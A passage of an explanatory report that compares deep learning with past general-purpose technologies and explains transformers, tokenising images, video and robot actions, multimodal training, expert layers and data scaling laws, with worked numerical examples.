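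Economists disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Some accept only steam, electricity and perhaps computers since the industrial revolution, while Bekar and colleagues include railways, lasers and the three-masted sailing ship. David and Wright worry that history is too short for so many separate revolutions. As Bekar and colleagues read them, Jovanovic and Rousseau require a lasting effect on the whole economy. Lasers would fail that test, because hospitals, shops and laboratories could use them without much reorganisation and national output showed no visible jump. If deep learning is general only in the way lasers are, its effect on growth could be modest.

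Hindsight is a more serious problem for forecasters. Bekar and colleagues accept that the computer was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no definite date when it became one. They argue that some candidates, such as biotechnology, show their potential early. Hydrogen fuel cells show that potential is not enough, because they have many of the right characteristics but nobody has made them efficient enough to spread through the economy.

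Nuclear power is a more famous disappointment. David recalls that the atomic age began with promises of electricity "too cheap to meter", and engineers also hoped to put reactors in aircraft and merchant ships. The US government cancelled its nuclear aircraft programme in 1961, and its cargo ship *Savannah* was out of service about a decade later. Reactors still drive submarines and some large warships, but their share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent in the early 2020s. Nuclear power fails Bekar and colleagues' test on substitutes, because coal and gas stations supply the same electricity, and nuclear stations gave factories no new uses for it. Histories that cover only steam, electricity and computers leave out such cases, and so make success look more likely than it is.

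Attempts to test the concept of a general-purpose technology with data have been inconclusive. Moser and Nicholas (2004) found that later patents citing electrical inventions covered a narrower range of fields than those citing some other inventions, and concluded that electricity did not qualify. Bekar and colleagues reply that a washing machine needs electricity to work, but its patent need not cite electricity. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) found only modest productivity gains from electricity, but Bekar and colleagues reply that newer versions of the theory do not predict a surge. In simulations by Carlaw and Lipsey, several general-purpose technologies overlap, and their effects often cancel out in the national totals.

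The reply about patents is convincing. The reply about productivity preserves the category but makes it much less useful for forecasting. If a general-purpose technology may or may not cause a productivity surge, we cannot predict whether growth will speed up, let alone when, just by classifying deep learning as one.

### Predicting speed from past lags

The length of a lag depends heavily on the starting date. In the table, each lag ends when the period with the strongest measured gains begins.

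| Technology | Starting point | Strong gains begin | Lag in years |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850 | 81 |
| Electricity, US | New York power station, 1882 | 1919 | 37 |
| Electricity, US | 1 percent of median industry, 1894 | 1919 | 25 |
| Computers, US | Mainframe forecasts an election, 1952 | 1996 | 44 |
| Computers, US | 1 percent of median industry, 1971 | 1996 | 25 |

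Steam clearly spread the slowest, but there is little evidence that computers spread faster than electricity. Their lags are equal under Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule, and computers took longer if one counts from early practical use.

Comin and Hobijn (2010) found in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* that countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated an average adoption lag of 45 years, with large differences between countries and technologies. But the adoption lag can shrink even if users still need as long to reorganise.

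Countries that start late can catch up quickly because others have already made the mistakes. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan had gone further than the United States by 1930, partly because many small workshops bought electric motors as their first machinery and had no steam engines to scrap. David and Wright report that productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, but this was still far below the American and Japanese rates of the 1920s. They suggest that American employers were more used to high wages and that American schools produced workers better suited to the new factories.

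Deep learning has an advantage over electricity because many users can reach it through computers and networks they already own, without waiting for the equivalent of a power grid. This should shorten the lag in adoption, but it does little for a business whose procedures, like the layout of a factory built around shafts, were designed for something else. Simultaneous gains across most industries, as in American manufacturing in the 1920s, would be better evidence that the slow part of adoption is over than falling prices, which are an unreliable guide given how unevenly computers spread. The three histories, with lags of between 25 and 81 years, are too few and too varied to establish when such gains will come.

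## How one architecture handles text, images, video and movement

Electric motors and microprocessors spread partly because very different industries could use the same component. The closest equivalent in deep learning is the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017 for translating text. Engineers now also use it to generate video and control robots, because they have worked out how to turn each kind of data into a sequence of tokens.

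### From tokens to a prediction

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each number with a vector, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, used vectors with 512 entries. They also added to each vector a pattern that depends on the token's position, because attention alone cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

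An attention layer lets each token draw information from the others. It multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and values are what it draws:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Dividing by √d_k stops these scores from growing as d_k increases. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1.

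Suppose the tokens are "the", "river" and "bank", and the layer is updating "bank". The numbers in this example are invented. Each key has four entries, so √d_k is 2.

| Token | Query of "bank" · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (3.2, 0.5). If the first entry stood for water and the second for money, attention would have moved "bank" towards the meaning "riverbank". Entries in real models rarely have such clear meanings.

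The original transformer runs eight attention calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that each can pick up different relations between words. The model adds the combined result to each token's existing vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the sequence passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model scores every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

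In a model that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. During training, the model can therefore predict every next token in a document at the same time without access to the answers.

### Turning data into tokens

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind model that handled text, images, games and a robot arm. Gato split text into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. Common words usually get a token of their own, while rare names and misspellings are split into several.

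In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. An image of H × W pixels with patches of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196. Each of these patches holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix turns into a vector. Patches do not come from a fixed vocabulary, so this method handles images as input but does not by itself give the model a list of possible outputs.

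Nearly all large image and video generators compress the picture first, according to *Generative Models* (2026). In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), a separate network called an autoencoder shrinks a 256 × 256 colour image to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each point, leaving 48 times fewer numbers. Cutting this grid into 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens. The transformer produces a new grid, and the autoencoder turns it into pixels.

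The simplest approach to video is to treat it as a series of images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) sample one frame per second and encode each frame separately. At 256 tokens per frame, a minute of video takes 15,360 tokens. At 24 frames per second, it would take 368,640. LingBot-Video, the model in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026), compresses the video and gives each token coordinates for time, height and width. It treats an image as a video with one frame. Even with compression, a high-resolution video can exceed a million tokens.

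Robot movements are continuous, but engineers can divide their range into bins. If a joint's position runs from −1 to 1 and there are 256 equal bins, each bin is about 0.008 wide, and a position of 0.5 becomes bin 192. If the robot moves the joint to the middle of the bin, the error is at most 0.004. Google's *RT-2* (2023) represents a movement as eight such numbers and processes them like words. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". Models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements are called vision-language-action models.

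Representing a robot's movements as tokens can produce long sequences. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), five steps of a robot with 14 dimensions of movement take 70 tokens. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a method called FAST, which shortens the sequence by rewriting the movements as a sum of waves and merging common combinations into single tokens. Other designs leave the movements continuous. *MMaDA-VLA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that these designs usually attach a module to a vision-language model, and the module outputs real numbers directly. This avoids rounding but adds a part that the language model did not have.

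### Two main objectives

The usual objective for text is next-token prediction, with the loss

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The same formula works for anything with a finite list of possible values. Gato used it to predict words, button presses and joint movements, but took images only as input.

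For images, video and other continuous data, many recent generators use flow matching. Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, set it out as follows. Take clean data x₀ and random noise x₁, and mix them in proportions set by t, a number between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network f receives the mixture and learns the direction from data to noise, x₁ − x₀, by minimising the average of

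‖f(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.2. Halfway between them, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.3, and the correct answer is −1, the noise minus the clean value. To generate the pixel, the program starts from the noise and moves the opposite way, from −0.2 to 0.8. In practice, many different images could have produced the same noisy one, and squared error pushes the network towards the average of their directions. One big step would therefore give a blurry mixture, so generators take a series of small steps and recalculate the direction each time. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps.

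Diffusion, the older method, uses a fixed schedule of noise levels (1,000 in Peebles and Xie's model), and the network typically learns to predict the noise itself. Its loss is ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε‖², where ε is the actual noise and ε_θ(x_t) is the network's prediction from the noisy image x_t. Diffusion is closely related to flow matching, because we can calculate the clean image from the noisy image, its noise level and a correct prediction of the noise, and then calculate the direction that flow matching uses.

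Tong and colleagues train one transformer on both objectives by adding the next-token loss for text to three times the flow-matching loss for images. Each text token attends only to earlier tokens, but tokens from the same frame all attend to one another, since a picture has no reading order.

A robot moves all its joints at once, so there is no natural order in which to predict their movements. Next-token prediction handles them one after another, and a mistake about one joint can carry over to the next. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues train the model to fill in randomly hidden tokens, whether they represent words, images or movements. To generate a movement, the model predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the most probable predictions and predicts the rest again.

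### How separate fields converged

Until the late 2010s, each kind of data tended to have its own type of network. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary, so it can't process the hundredth word until it has processed the first 99.

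Vaswani and colleagues showed in 2017 that a model could translate without recurrence. Their larger model beat the best earlier systems at English–German translation by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Training the model took three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the transformer to images with their vision transformer. In 2022, Gato handled many kinds of task with a single set of 1.2 billion weights, though the specialised agents that generated its training data for Atari games still played them better. Diffusion models for image generation relied on the U-Net, a mostly convolutional design, until late 2022, when Peebles and Xie replaced it with a nearly standard transformer and set a record for image quality on a common benchmark. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently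 via μP* (2025) notes that transformers had displaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models by 2025. In 2023, *RT-2* applied transformers to robot control by fine-tuning models already trained on web images and text.

### What the systems of 2026 share

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish few details of their models' designs, so the evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka finds in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that language models are still structurally similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, with refinements to attention, position markers and the feed-forward networks.

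The most widespread change is the expert layer, which replaces one feed-forward network with many smaller ones and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model hold more weights without using them all on every token. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes expert layers as a feature of every major open-weight language model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026. Ma and colleagues applied them to video. They tried 64, 128 and 256 experts while keeping 1.4 billion weights active per token, and chose 128 because going from 128 to 256 helped little.

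Systems differ more in how they convert their data. Chefer and colleagues use the same transformer design for images, video and audio, but with a different autoencoder for each. Tong and colleagues compared ways of encoding images. An encoder trained to match images with captions gave better results than autoencoders trained for compression, both in generating images and in answering questions about them. Feeding in raw pixels came fairly close on questions but did worse at generation. Some of the tailoring to each kind of data has therefore moved from the main network into the encoders.

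A few designs also replace most of the attention layers. When a transformer generates text, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. State-space layers such as Mamba-2 instead keep a fixed-size summary of those tokens, much as recurrent networks did. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that consist mainly of state-space and expert layers, with a few attention layers for retrieving exact details. The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active per token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) shows that Nvidia extended a text-only hybrid of this kind to handle images and video during the later stages of training.

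### Why a general design can win

A correct built-in assumption reduces the data a network needs, because the network does not have to learn it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, but more accurate when both were trained on about 300 million. Their best model reached 88.6 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, against 87.5 percent for a leading convolutional network pretrained on the same images, and took about a quarter as much computing time to train. With enough examples, the transformer could learn how neighbouring pixels relate without being limited to the patterns that convolutions handle well.

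Transformers also suit the available hardware. A recurrent layer takes as many consecutive steps as there are tokens, while an attention layer handles all the tokens in a fixed number of steps. Most of its computation is multiplying large matrices, which graphics processors do quickly. More specialised kinds of attention for images existed before 2020 and needed fewer calculations in theory, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that they were hard to run efficiently on these chips.

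Finally, a shared design lets teams reuse engineering from other fields instead of solving the same problems again. The vision transformer could run almost unchanged on software written for language models. Ma and colleagues borrowed the structure of their expert layers from DeepSeek's language models, along with the method for spreading work evenly among the experts.

The flip-flops that replaced clock gears succeeded through a similar pooling of costs. According to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, such circuits could also spread to washing machines and cars' fuel systems because these products turn an input into a result through a series of steps, most of which binary circuits can carry out, though often very inefficiently. A digital watch needs a chain of 15 flip-flops, each halving the rate, to slow a quartz crystal's 32,768 vibrations a second to one tick a second.

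Tokens put different kinds of data into one form that a standard network can process, much as binary logic let standard components work in many different machines. A general network that needs three times as many calculations as a tailored one is still cheaper if standard hardware and software make each calculation cost less than a third as much. Standardisation makes the engineering cheaper, but someone must still supply the data that a transformer has to learn from, whereas a flip-flop (a basic binary circuit) works in a new product as soon as an engineer connects it.

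### Objections to a single design

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, seem to rule out a general-purpose learner. They show that no method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. Suppose four pictures are each labelled "cat" or "dog", every possible labelling is equally likely, and a program has the labels for three of them. Whatever rule it uses, it will label the fourth picture correctly half the time.

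But the problems people care about are a tiny and unusual subset of all possible problems. Text, images and movements all have parts that depend on one another and patterns that recur, and a transformer can learn this kind of structure. The theorems do show that its success must depend on some assumptions, and that it may do worse than other methods in fields with a different structure. The results with 1.3 million images suggest that it may also do worse where data are scarce and experts already know the right assumptions.

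Long sequences are a practical problem for attention. It computes a score for every pair of tokens, so ten times as many tokens means a hundred times as many scores. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that the work in an attention layer grows with n²d and in a recurrent layer with nd², where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each vector. With d = 512, an attention layer needs about a fifth as much work as a recurrent layer for a 100-token sentence, but almost 2,000 times as much for a million tokens of video.

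Compressing images and video reduces n. Hybrid models avoid much of the remaining computation, and the evidence for them is getting stronger. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer with a closely matched model in which three of every four layers are recurrent. The hybrid learned more from the same amount of text. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) explains that the combination can work well because attention retrieves specific items accurately, while recurrent layers track a situation as it changes. But MiniMax, a Chinese company, went back to full attention for its M2 model after using a form that needs less computation, as jianyuh (2025) records in *LLM Architecture Evolution*.

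Shared engineering can also make it harder for the field to move to a new architecture. If chips and software are built around transformers, a better design may look worse because nobody has optimised for it. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that developers still disagree about whether the gains from hybrids are worth the cost and risk of switching. Nvidia's 550-billion-weight hybrid shows that change is possible, but Mamba-2 was easier to adopt because its inventors reformulated its calculations to consist largely of matrix multiplication, like a transformer's. Designs that cannot be reformulated this way are much harder to adopt.

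Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, criticizes the training objective more than the network. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at the startup AMI and considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued that next-word prediction suits code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the physical world is much harder to predict. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

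LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns an observation o into an abstract vector, and a predictor P estimates the next vector from the current one and an action a. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the loss as the average of

‖P(E(o_k), g(a_k)) − E(o_{k+1})‖² + λR(E)

where g encodes the action. The model never has to predict the exact flicker of light on a wall, because the encoder can leave it out. Without the last term, though, the encoder could give every observation the same vector and make perfect but useless predictions. R penalises this, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun as a co-author, trained a model of this kind with only 15 million weights on a single graphics processor. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models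 based on large pretrained networks, and performed competitively on a range of simple control tasks.

Other evidence suggests that the best training objective depends on the task. A study cited in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) found that training a video model to predict rather than reconstruct made its internal representations more useful for choosing actions. But when Chefer and colleagues trained a video generator to match the representations of V-JEPA 2, a large model of LeCun's type, its videos got worse. According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), V-JEPA 2 is also slow to use for control because it must search through possible action sequences before each move. The comparison with a teenager learning to drive is weaker than it looks, because the teenager has already spent about 17 years learning how objects move.

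Even if LeCun is right, the transformer could remain the common component. V-JEPA 2 is a vision transformer, and some developers already feed representations from JEPA models into existing vision-language-action models. Robotics would lose more of its shared pretraining than of its shared engineering, because a language model would no longer be the natural starting point for a robot.

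## What happens when one model learns from several kinds of data

Using the same architecture for several kinds of data reduces engineering work. Training one model on all of them could also reduce the amount of data needed, if learning from video makes the model better at text, or the other way round. Researchers call this transfer. The opposite is interference, where the model does worse than separate models would because it has to use the same weights for both kinds of data.

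Commercial models are poor evidence here, because developers have often added images to a language model they had already trained. Any of the finished model's skills may come from that earlier training. In cleaner tests, researchers train every model from scratch and change only the data.

### Adding images and video to text

Tong and colleagues trained their baseline model on 520 billion tokens of web text. They trained other models on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included video labelled with actions. They measured performance on text by perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

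The model trained on text and video predicted held-out web text slightly better than the text-only baseline, while the one trained on text and captioned images did worst. On a collection of notes that differed more from the training text, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone, but text and video was again the best mixture.

The captions probably harm text prediction by drawing the model away from ordinary prose. To check this, Tong and colleagues turned samples of text into vectors and measured how far three sets of captions lay from the web text. Captions collected from the web were closest (0.196), followed by those from a stock-photo library (0.215) and machine-written ones (0.286). The two more distant sets harmed text prediction more. The comparison covers only three sets, but the explanation also fits the finding that the videos, which came without text, did no harm.

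Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the pictures the model generated. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of question-answering data plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images was better at answering questions about pictures than one trained on 100 billion tokens of question-answering data alone.

At a training budget of 10²¹ operations, the joint model matched or beat models trained only on text or only on generating images from text:

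| Measure | Joint model | Single-purpose model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Perplexity on notes (lower is better) | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Distance of generated from real images, FID (lower is better) | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| Match between images and detailed prompts, DPG (higher is better) | 0.622 | 0.598 |

Two design choices helped the joint model. Its image encoder was already trained, so only the transformer started from scratch. Text and image tokens also shared attention layers but had separate feed-forward networks, which avoided some interference between them. In another comparison, sharing the feed-forward networks raised perplexity from 15.13 to 15.93.

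### Where other experiments agree and disagree

The gain in image generation seems to come at least partly from text teaching the model about images, and not only from better reading of the written prompts used in the tests. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up from Meta with a similar model, also trained models to generate images without prompts. With image data fixed at 50 billion tokens, adding up to 200 billion tokens of text lowered the image loss with and without prompts. However, the extra text also meant up to five times as much training overall. Data for describing images made the models slightly worse at language, and data for generating images made little difference to it.

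In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models without a pretrained image encoder. The models all trained on 250 billion text tokens, and their average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same whether or not they also trained on images. Those trained on images did better on written puzzles about mazes and maps, especially the larger models.

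They also estimated that when image data equalled 30 percent of the text, the model needed about 10 percent less computation on text to reach a given text loss. But the images also required computation, so the total rose by about 17 percent (1.3 × 0.90 = 1.17). Without the improvement in learning text, the total would have risen by 30 percent, so the improvement offset a little over 40 percent of that increase.

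The strongest contrary evidence comes from Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, who fitted a formula to 268 training runs with text, images and audio. For two kinds of data, the part that describes transfer is

D_eff = D × exp(v·h)

Here D is the number of tokens of one kind, h is the other kind's share of all tokens, and v is negative if the other kind interferes. The fitted v for the effect of images on text is −0.56, so in a mixture of 10 percent images and 90 percent text, each text token is worth about 95 percent of its normal value. The fitted v for the effect of text on images is similar, at −0.58, but each image token is worth only about 59 percent of its normal value because text makes up most of the mixture. With a separate term for competition for weights, the model handles images in this mixture as if it had less than half its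 weights.

When Khandelwal and colleagues separated the two image tasks, text helped the model describe images (+0.40) but interfered with generating them (−0.72). The disagreement with the Meta experiments is therefore mainly about generation. Several design differences could explain it. Khandelwal's models predict images as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while Meta's main experiments use flow matching and separate feed-forward networks. The evidence is stronger for competition than for harmful transfer, since dropping the competition term raises the formula's average error by 38 percent, while dropping the transfer terms hardly changes it.

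Adding images late in training may be riskier than training on text and images together. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) fine-tuned small language models together with image encoders, on data that included video similar to what a young child sees. The language scores never exceeded those of the original text-only models, and one design lost 10 to 14 percent on ordinary captioned images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also found that models trained on images late rely too much on what they learned from text.

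### Why vision may need more data as models grow

Even if text and images do not interfere, they may call for different amounts of training. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on less data or a small one on more. Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each budget, estimated which size gave the lowest loss, and fitted

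N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

As the compute budget C grows, the best model size grows in proportion to C^a and the best amount of training data in proportion to C^b. For language, a is 0.47 and b is 0.53. For vision, a is 0.37 and b is 0.63. When the budget grows tenfold, the best amount of text therefore increases by a factor of 3.4 and the best amount of image data by a factor of 4.3.

The gap is wider between models of different sizes. Since N ∝ C^a, the budget grows as N^(1/a), and the best amount of data therefore grows as N^(b/a). This exponent is 0.53/0.47 ≈ 1.13 for language and 0.63/0.37 ≈ 1.70 for vision. Dividing one by the other gives

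vision data / language data ∝ N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57

Increasing a model's size from 1 billion to 100 billion weights multiplies the best ratio of image data to text by 100^0.57, or about 14. Increasing it to 1 trillion multiplies the ratio by 1,000^0.57, or about 51. If equal amounts of text and image data were best for the smallest model, the largest would need about 51 times as much image data as text. Its developer would have to leave vision undertrained or use far more computation than language alone would justify.

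These are long extrapolations. Training a trillion weights on just a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, thousands of times the 10²¹ budget in the comparison above. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If vision's exponent b were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the ratio would grow 13 times instead of 51. Other teams have not found the same gap:

| Experiments | b for language | b for vision |
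|---|---:|---:|
| Tong and colleagues, without expert layers | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, with expert layers | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wu and colleagues | about 0.35 | 0.31–0.38 |

A slightly different fit in an appendix by Khandelwal and colleagues implies an exponent of about 0.53 for vision, still well below 0.63. The exponent may depend on what the model has to predict. Tong and colleagues measured the loss in generating images, Khandelwal and colleagues combined image tokens with caption tokens, and Wu and colleagues tested how well their models understood images. Vision's growing need for data is therefore plausible for image generators but not established for visual data in general.

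### How expert layers narrow the gap

The router in an expert layer, or mixture of experts, scores every expert for each token and picks those with the highest scores. Suppose there are four experts, each token uses two, and the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The router picks the first two and adds their outputs with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, in proportion to their scores.

Without correction, a router can send most tokens to a few experts. In the video model of Ma and colleagues, each expert has a bias that affects whether the router picks it but not how the router weights its output. Training lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones. If the first expert's bias fell to −0.5, its selection score would be 0.4, and the router would send the token to the second and third experts instead.

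Tong and colleagues kept about 1.5 billion weights active per token and increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,008, which raised the total number of weights from 2.3 billion to 51 billion. Both text prediction and image generation improved throughout.

Expert layers also halved the gap between the exponents, from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same arithmetic as before, vision's relative need for data then grows as about N^0.34, where N counts only active weights. It grows about 5 times between 1 billion and 100 billion active weights, and 10 times between 1 billion and 1 trillion. The gap narrows almost entirely because language now needs more data, likely because idle experts supply the extra weights that language benefits from, so more of the budget can go to data. This makes vision and language easier to train together, but it doesn't reduce the demand for images, and it increases the demand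 for text, which is in limited supply.

At 10²¹ operations, the joint model with expert layers was slightly worse at web text than a text-only model with expert layers (a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0) and slightly better at images. In these experiments, pooling the data caused little loss in performance, but it did not always improve performance on text.

### One model or several under one roof?

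Experts often specialize in text or images, even though nobody programs the router to assign them that way. Tong and colleagues called an expert a text expert if text tokens were routed to it more than three times as often as image tokens. Most experts were text experts by this definition. Vision experts and mixed experts were more common in later layers, and a model used largely the same experts to describe images as to generate them. *MoEMB* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search, with separate experts in early layers and shared ones in later layers. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) found a distinct group of image experts in Qwen3-VL, a released model.

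How often tokens use an expert does not show whether the model needs it. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, tested this by removing experts. In Qwen3-VL, 727 of 6,144 experts processed image tokens almost exclusively. Removing all 727 lowered average accuracy on visual perception tests by less than one percentage point, no more than removing the same number at random.

Removing 424 experts that both images and text used lowered accuracy on questions about pictures by 31.5 points. Nearly all of the drop came from removing them where the model processed the question and answer. Removing them only for image tokens lowered accuracy by 1 point. Accuracy on a text-only science test also fell by 22 points, so the experts that mattered most for picture questions were also important for language.

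Some of the sorting is a by-product of load balancing. When Ge and colleagues switched off the balancing bias in another model, Kimi-VL, the number of image-only experts fell from 144 to 53 and the model's behaviour did not change. These models are therefore more unified than a map of their experts suggests.

There are exceptions. Silencing every expert for image tokens lowered Gemma-4's score by 26 points, compared with 2 or 3 in the other two models, and all three models got worse at reading text in images. Qwen3-VL joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model, so the encoder may have done most of the visual processing before the image reached the experts. A model that generates pictures might need its image experts more.

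Different kinds of data do not necessarily help each other when they share experts. In the models of Khandelwal and colleagues, text and images used the same experts in nearly the same proportions but still competed for weights.

### Video models as world models

A world model predicts the result of an action. Tong and colleagues gave their model four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, such as a distance and a turn, and trained it to generate the resulting view. To plan a route, a program tried 120 two-second sequences of movements, compared each predicted final view with a picture of the goal, and averaged the five best sequences.

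A model trained on 50 billion tokens each of navigation data and general video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Text and captioned images also helped, but less than video did. In a second experiment totalling 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation data made up about 1 percent. The model had apparently learned from general video most of what it needed about how a scene changes as the camera moves, and used the navigation data mainly to learn how movements were written.

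The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of general video. At 256 tokens per frame, 100 billion tokens is about 390 million frames, so the navigation-only model probably saw the same recordings many times. Two-second routes are also an easy case, since a robot can plan them without knowing much about force or contact. Ma and colleagues argue that internet video does not guarantee physical accuracy when objects touch and move each other. They added footage from robots and rewarded their model for physically plausible results.

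Video generators can also do visual tasks they weren't specifically trained for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that Google's Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, edit images, simulate tool use and solve some mazes and symmetry puzzles. They expect video models to become general-purpose for vision, as language models did for text. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) cites a later study in which video generators outlined organs in CT scans and predicted later phases of a scan.

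These demonstrations are good evidence of breadth but weak evidence of reliability, because a model that solves some mazes may fail on many others. The tasks also may not have been new to the model, even though it wasn't specifically trained on them, since web video probably includes people solving mazes and editing pictures. The controlled navigation experiments are narrower, but they give better evidence of transfer because we know what data each model received.

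## How much data a model needs, and what can replace it

When a field has little data of its own, a larger model may not help much. Researchers use a scaling law to estimate when this happens. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Forecasts that language models will run out of human-written text are also based on this formula.

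### What more data is worth

The most widely used scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average next-token loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data.

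Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Take a model with 10 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text:

| Weights | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
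| 40 billion | 20 billion | 0.099 | 0.356 | 2.272 |
| 10 billion | 80 billion | 0.160 | 0.214 | 2.192 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | 0 | 0.356 | 2.173 |

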